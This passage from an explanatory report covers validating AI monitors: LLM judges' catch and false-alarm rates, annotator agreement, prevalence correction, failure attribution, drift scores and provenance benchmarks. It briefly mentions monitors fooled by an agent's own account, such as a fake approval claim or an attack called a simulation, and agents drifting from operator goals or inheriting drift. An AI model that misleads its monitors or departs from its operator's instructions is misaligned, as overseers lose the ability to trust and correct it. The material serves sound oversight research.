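7. Repeat the test whenever the judge's model, its instructions or the agent changes.

For step 6, suppose 46 of every 1,000 replies contain a false promise. At a high cutoff, the judge catches 70% of them and flags 5% of the good replies. At a low cutoff, it catches 90% and flags 20%. The low cutoff produces about 152 more alerts and catches about 9 more false promises. If each alert costs 1 euro for an employee to review, the low cutoff is worth it only if a false promise costs the shop more than about 17 euros.

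Step 7 needs some care with small numbers. Say the old judge caught 70 of 100 false promises in the test set. After the provider updates the model, the judge misses 12 of those 70 and catches 6 that it used to miss, for a total of 64. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 about a quarter of the time, so the shop would need more cases before blaming the update for the drop.

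### How far two people agree

Agreement is easy to overstate when the property is rare. Suppose two employees label 200 replies:

| | Second employee: false promise | Second employee: fine |
|---|---|---|
| First employee: false promise | 12 | 6 |
| First employee: fine | 6 | 176 |

They agree on 188 replies, or 94%. But two people who each flagged 9% of the replies at random would already agree about 83.6% of the time (0.09² + 0.91²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

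$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.63$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Even without kappa, the table shows the problem, because the employees agreed on only 12 of the 24 replies that at least one of them flagged.

If the shop treated the first employee's labels as correct, the second employee would have a catch rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. A judge with a catch rate of 70% would find false promises about as well as the second employee, so rewriting the decision rule would probably help more than buying a better model.

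Wang and colleagues call agreement between annotators the ceiling on any score measured against their labels. This is roughly right if each case is labelled by one person. If several annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on a label, that label is probably better than their initial ones, and an LLM judge could match it more often than the annotators first matched each other.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

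Suppose the judge flags 8% of a month's replies. In validation it caught 70% of false promises and passed 95% of good replies. Statisticians call the second figure specificity, and it means a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 8% is not the share of replies with false promises, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the cases that the judge missed. If $b$ is the true share, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged replies is

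$$q = c\,b + f\,(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

Here the correction gives (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 4.6%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 462 would contain a false promise. The judge would flag 323 of those and 477 replies without one, 800 in all. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If the shop measured the 5% false-alarm rate on 400 good replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%. The corrected rate would be 7.5% at the low end and 1.6% at the high end. An error in the catch rate matters less here: catch rates of 60% and 80% would give corrected rates of 5.5% and 4.0%. For this purpose, the shop should spend most of its labelling time on good replies.

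The catch rate is still hard to measure, because 1,000 random replies would contain only about 46 false promises, enough to estimate it to within about 13 percentage points. The shop can write false promises into more replies, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own, so it should report a separate catch rate for each group.

Weak judges make these problems worse, because the formula divides any error in the flagged share by $c-f$. For Mohammadi's reply-only judge, that difference is 0.28 (61% minus 33%), so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about 3.6 points in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the flagged share doesn't depend on how common the fault is, so it can't be used to estimate it.

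The correction also assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in use as in the test. If it flagged only 4% of the month's replies, the formula would give −1.5%, a sign that the false-alarm rate is probably lower in practice than in validation. The assumption also matters when comparing versions of an agent. If the flagged share fell from 8% to 7% after an update, the corrected rate would fall from 4.6% to 3.1%, a reduction of a third. But the new version might just write shorter replies that set off fewer false alarms. Labelling a sample of replies from each version would show whether the true rate fell or only the false-alarm rate did.

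### Judges that read whole traces

Studies of agents often report a single agreement figure for their labels, such as the 93% in OpenClawBench. If about 9% of the sampled runs had anomalies, as in the full collection, labelling every run as clean would have matched people's verdicts about 91% of the time. A single agreement figure is better than none, but a deployer can't work out the catch rate or the false-alarm rate from it.

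Those rates also need to be separate for each kind of fault. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge, for instance, was excellent on four types of fault but poor at spotting invented promises. An overall average would have hidden the weakness that matters most to the shop.

Several results from 2026 suggest what the matched pairs for a trace judge should vary:

| Possible influence | Reason to suspect it | Matched pair |
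|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors missed an attack that the model described as a simulation | The same unapproved payment, with and without the sentence "an employee approved this" |
| Length | A model reading very long transcripts for METR overlooked a large amount of data | The same fault in a 10-step run and in one with 200 extra lookups |
| The judge's instructions | Agent-Sentry's judge caught far fewer attacks with plainer instructions | The same run under two wordings of the same decision rule |
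| A shared model | GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about | The same run, with the agent's text reworded by another model |

The correct verdict is the same within each pair, so if the judge's verdict changes, something other than the fault affected it. For long traces, it also makes sense to plant the same fault near the beginning, middle and end and score each position separately, because an average could hide the judge's failure to notice faults in the middle.

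The shop can test reliability by running the judge several times on each trace. Taking the majority of five verdicts reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. If the judge accepts a false claim of approval once, it will probably accept it in most of the five runs. High agreement between repeated verdicts therefore can't replace human labels.

### Finding the agent or step that caused a failure

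When a run with several agents fails, developers want to know which agent to fix and where it went wrong. Answering that requires a claim about cause, which is harder to check than a claim that a reply contains a promise. Wang and colleagues describe three efforts to test or train tools that make such causal claims, and these efforts get their answers in different ways.

| Resource | Where the answers come from | Main risk |
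|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | People annotate errors in traces | Annotators may reasonably choose different steps |
| AgenTracer | Researchers replay runs with changes and inject faults | A replay may differ from the original for other reasons |
| Aegis | Software injects errors and records the faulty agent and the type of error | Injected errors may not resemble natural ones |

This Aegis is unrelated to the firewall of the same name. Its data pairs good runs with faulty ones, which helps validation because a tool can't score well just by recognising which topics tend to go wrong. But the injected error may not be the cause of a failure, since a later agent may correct it or the run may fail for another reason. Rerunning both versions several times would show whether the injected error makes failure more likely.

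Even with perfect records, the question of which agent caused a failure can have more than one right answer. Suppose the support agent passes on a refund of 195 euros instead of 180, and the payment agent skips its check against the order total. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the overpayment. If the answer key lists only the support agent, a tool that picks each agent half the time scores 50%, even though all its answers are correct.

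Wang and colleagues offer three ways to score such cases but don't choose among them. A benchmark can accept every answer that fits its written conventions, weight each link by how many annotators drew it, or keep only the links that a replay shows to be necessary. The third option leaves out a second cause that would have been enough by itself. For the shop, accepting both agents makes the most sense, since it has two mistakes to fix.

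The number of candidates also affects the score. In a run with three agents and 30 steps, a random guess is right about the agent 33% of the time and about the step 3%. Without that baseline, accuracies such as those of Nian, Cao and colleagues are hard to interpret.

The shop could also test a tool without labels by using it to identify the faulty step in each of 40 failed runs, correcting that step, and continuing the run from there. Suppose 22 of the runs then succeed, compared with 6 after correcting a random step and 5 after rerunning without any correction. The tool is evidently finding steps worth correcting, whether or not an annotator would have chosen the same ones. The rerun without a correction is necessary because some failed runs succeed when repeated.

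### Drift scores built from text

The word "drift" covers several different measurements. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise its own answers to 189 programming, maths and factual tasks for up to 20 rounds. Their Goal Drift Index measures how far each answer has moved from the first one:

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}$$

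The semantic part subtracts the cosine similarity of the two answers from one and halves the result. The lexical part compares their vocabulary, and the structural part compares features such as length, lists and code blocks. The distributional part compares a set of recent embeddings with the original ones.

Human experts marked which calibration answers had drifted substantially, and the method selects the weights and cutoff that best reproduce those marks, which gave a cutoff of 0.44. But the calibration set was very small, and the paper gives its size as both 18 tasks and 6. Weights and a cutoff fitted to so few tasks can match the experts well and still fail on new tasks, so the index needs to be tested on answers not used in the fitting. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The count beside the 27.5% figure is 173 of 189, which is 91.5%.

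The published results allow a rough check of the index against rule violations. Answers to the factual tasks broke explicit rules 170 times, mostly by making things up, while answers to the programming and maths tasks never did. Yet the index hardly separates the factual tasks from the other two domains. It averaged 0.354 for the factual tasks, 0.320 for programming and 0.330 for maths, with standard deviations of about 0.12. Averages can hide a relation between individual scores and violations, so a better test would compare the scores of answers that broke a rule with those of answers that didn't.

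Corrections also confound the index, because replacing a wrong first answer with a right one counts as drift. Matched pairs could test this by comparing a correction with an equally large change for the worse. A small edit can also reverse the meaning while barely changing the score. If SAHOO's encoder scored the "withhold" and "administer" instructions from Frias's audit as the drift guard's encoder did, the semantic part would add less than 0.01 to an index with a cutoff of 0.44.

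Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model was already misaligned at the start, staying close to its first answer is no reassurance. Frias also cites 2026 work by Rath suggesting that embedding-based measures of agents' behaviour are less sensitive than people to shifts in meaning. For now, a high drift score is a reason to look at the answers, but a low one is only weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

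### Drift scores built from actions

Where a goal is specific enough, code can measure drift from what the agent does. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the main experiments, the agent had to maximise profit while messages urged it to favour low emissions. At each step $t$, drift depends on how much money is in stocks that fit the goal and how much is in stocks that don't:

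$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{fitting}} - B_{\text{unfitting}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

If 70% of the budget is in stocks that fit the goal and 30% is in others, the drift score is 0.3. Calculating it requires no embedding or LLM judge, because the simulation determines which stocks fit.

The drift score still doesn't measure only loyalty to the goal. Menon and colleagues noticed that some agents wrote as if they were following the goal but had drift scores above zero. They suspected the instructions were the cause, so they compared two prompts that differed only in whether they explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal perfectly with the explicit prompt but had trouble doing so with the vaguer one. For most other models, the difference was small. This is the matched comparison of step 4, and it showed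 that an unclear prompt can raise the drift score of an agent that is trying to comply.

The drift score measures departure from the operator's instructions, so whether a high score indicates bad behaviour depends on what those instructions are. In a second environment, agents managing an emergency room's queue were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Drift was the share of possible ordering mistakes found in the queue, so an agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front would get a higher drift score.

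Drift scores also depend on the test conditions. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of ordinary pressure. But two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally continued in the wrong direction when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. A good score on fresh runs may not apply to agents that inherit long histories or each other's work, so deployers of such agents should validate on runs that start that way.

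The shop could use the same approach for refunds that exceed the order total, but it should add up the excess over the month. Menon and colleagues score the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero, but a refund stays paid whatever the agent does later.

### A run that can declare itself invalid

Even a valid measure gives a meaningless number if the equipment fails during the run. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) presents an agent that checks for this automatically. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. Language models may only submit proposals in a fixed format, and ordinary code determines what the agent accepts as true. A rule counts as tested only if the agent logged its prediction before acting and the code then matched the prediction with what happened.

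The system excludes a run from the results in any of three cases:

- The code rejects more than 25% of the entries that one of the model components tries to write.
- A prompt exceeds its size limit.
- The model repeats too few of the marked dummy entries that the system places in each part of the prompt. This suggests that some of the text is not reaching the model or that the model is ignoring it.

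Four of the first eight runs failed these checks, and Arjmandi reports that each failure revealed a real defect. A separate bug credited clicks to the wrong object, which produced 96 false records in a single run and made the agent appear to drift. Arjmandi found it because the system scores a wrong target separately from an abandoned plan.

He then used the system to test what keeps an agent on its plan. When code enforced a stored plan, the agent abandoned none of its steps, for an abandonment score of 0.00. Without the store, the score rose to 1.00. This second score compares the agent with the plan the full system would have followed, which the software computed in the background.

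The agent without the store never saw that plan, so departing from it isn't the same as giving up a goal. The result also comes from one game, and only two of the three runs without the store produced a score. There are no human labels showing whether the departures were mistakes, and the score can't be checked against success in the game because the agent completed no level in 52 runs. Arjmandi states prominently that no levels were completed and claims only to have isolated a mechanism.

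The validity checks are worth copying even if the drift result doesn't hold up. Before calculating a monthly violation rate, the shop could require a complete trace for at least 99% of the refunds on the payment provider's list, and publish no rate if fewer have one. It should set that threshold in advance and report how many days or runs it excluded. Difficult runs may be the ones that break the recording, and dropping them without a count would make the agent look better than it is.

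### Benchmarks for the whole provenance record

Each measure so far covers one part of a run. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue covers evidence, tool results, memory, claims, changes outside the agent and recovery from errors together. They sorted the benchmarks into six families and gave each family the rating of its best member, which makes the coverage look better than it is. Even so, no family got the top rating for provenance links, which requires released labels for at least three of their nine relations, or for recovery, which requires a score for how well a system repairs a failure.

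To fill these gaps, somebody has to label the links, release runs that others can replay, and score repairs, because adding more tasks of the usual kind wouldn't fill them. For instance, if a refund agent acted on a false memory, a recovery benchmark would check whether the system invalidated the memory and found the other refunds that relied on it.

Wang and colleagues also found no agreed definition for four measures that an auditor might want:

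| Measure | Question | How to get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | What share of the events and links that occurred is in the record? | Run a reference harness that records everything |
| Dependency coverage | What share of the causal links does the record contain? | Change each candidate source and replay |
| Temporal consistency | Does the record contradict itself, for example by using an item after invalidating it? | Check the record alone and count the violations |
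| Provenance accuracy | Are the recorded links correct? | Open, because several graphs can be defensible |

Nian and colleagues' metrics, such as action coverage, are one proposal for the first of these, but a shared definition would have to specify which events count.

Wang and colleagues advise scoring inferred links separately from logged ones. Suppose a graph has 90 logged links, all correct, and 10 links inferred by a model, of which 4 are correct. Overall accuracy is 94%, but only 40% of the inferred links are correct. Any claim that the order record supported the refund would be an inferred link. A developer could raise the overall figure further by logging more routine steps.

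The survey's ratings record whether a benchmark offers a capability and "never its quality", so weak and strong labels get the same mark. A benchmark gets the top mark for evidence labels if it releases them for each case and calculates a metric from them. Wang and colleagues call measures such as faithfulness "established", meaning that existing benchmarks use them. Nobody independently coded the ratings or the selection of papers, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own.

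Frias writes that the validity of similarity instruments is outside the survey's scope, but the survey's definitions bear on the question. Under those definitions, a shared topic isn't enough to show that one text derives from another or that a passage supports a claim. The survey also describes Ragas as scoring answers with model judges, but the answer relevance measure in Ragas is an average of cosine similarities. A deployer who picks a measure from the survey's catalogue therefore still has to look up how it calculates its score and who labelled the cases behind it.
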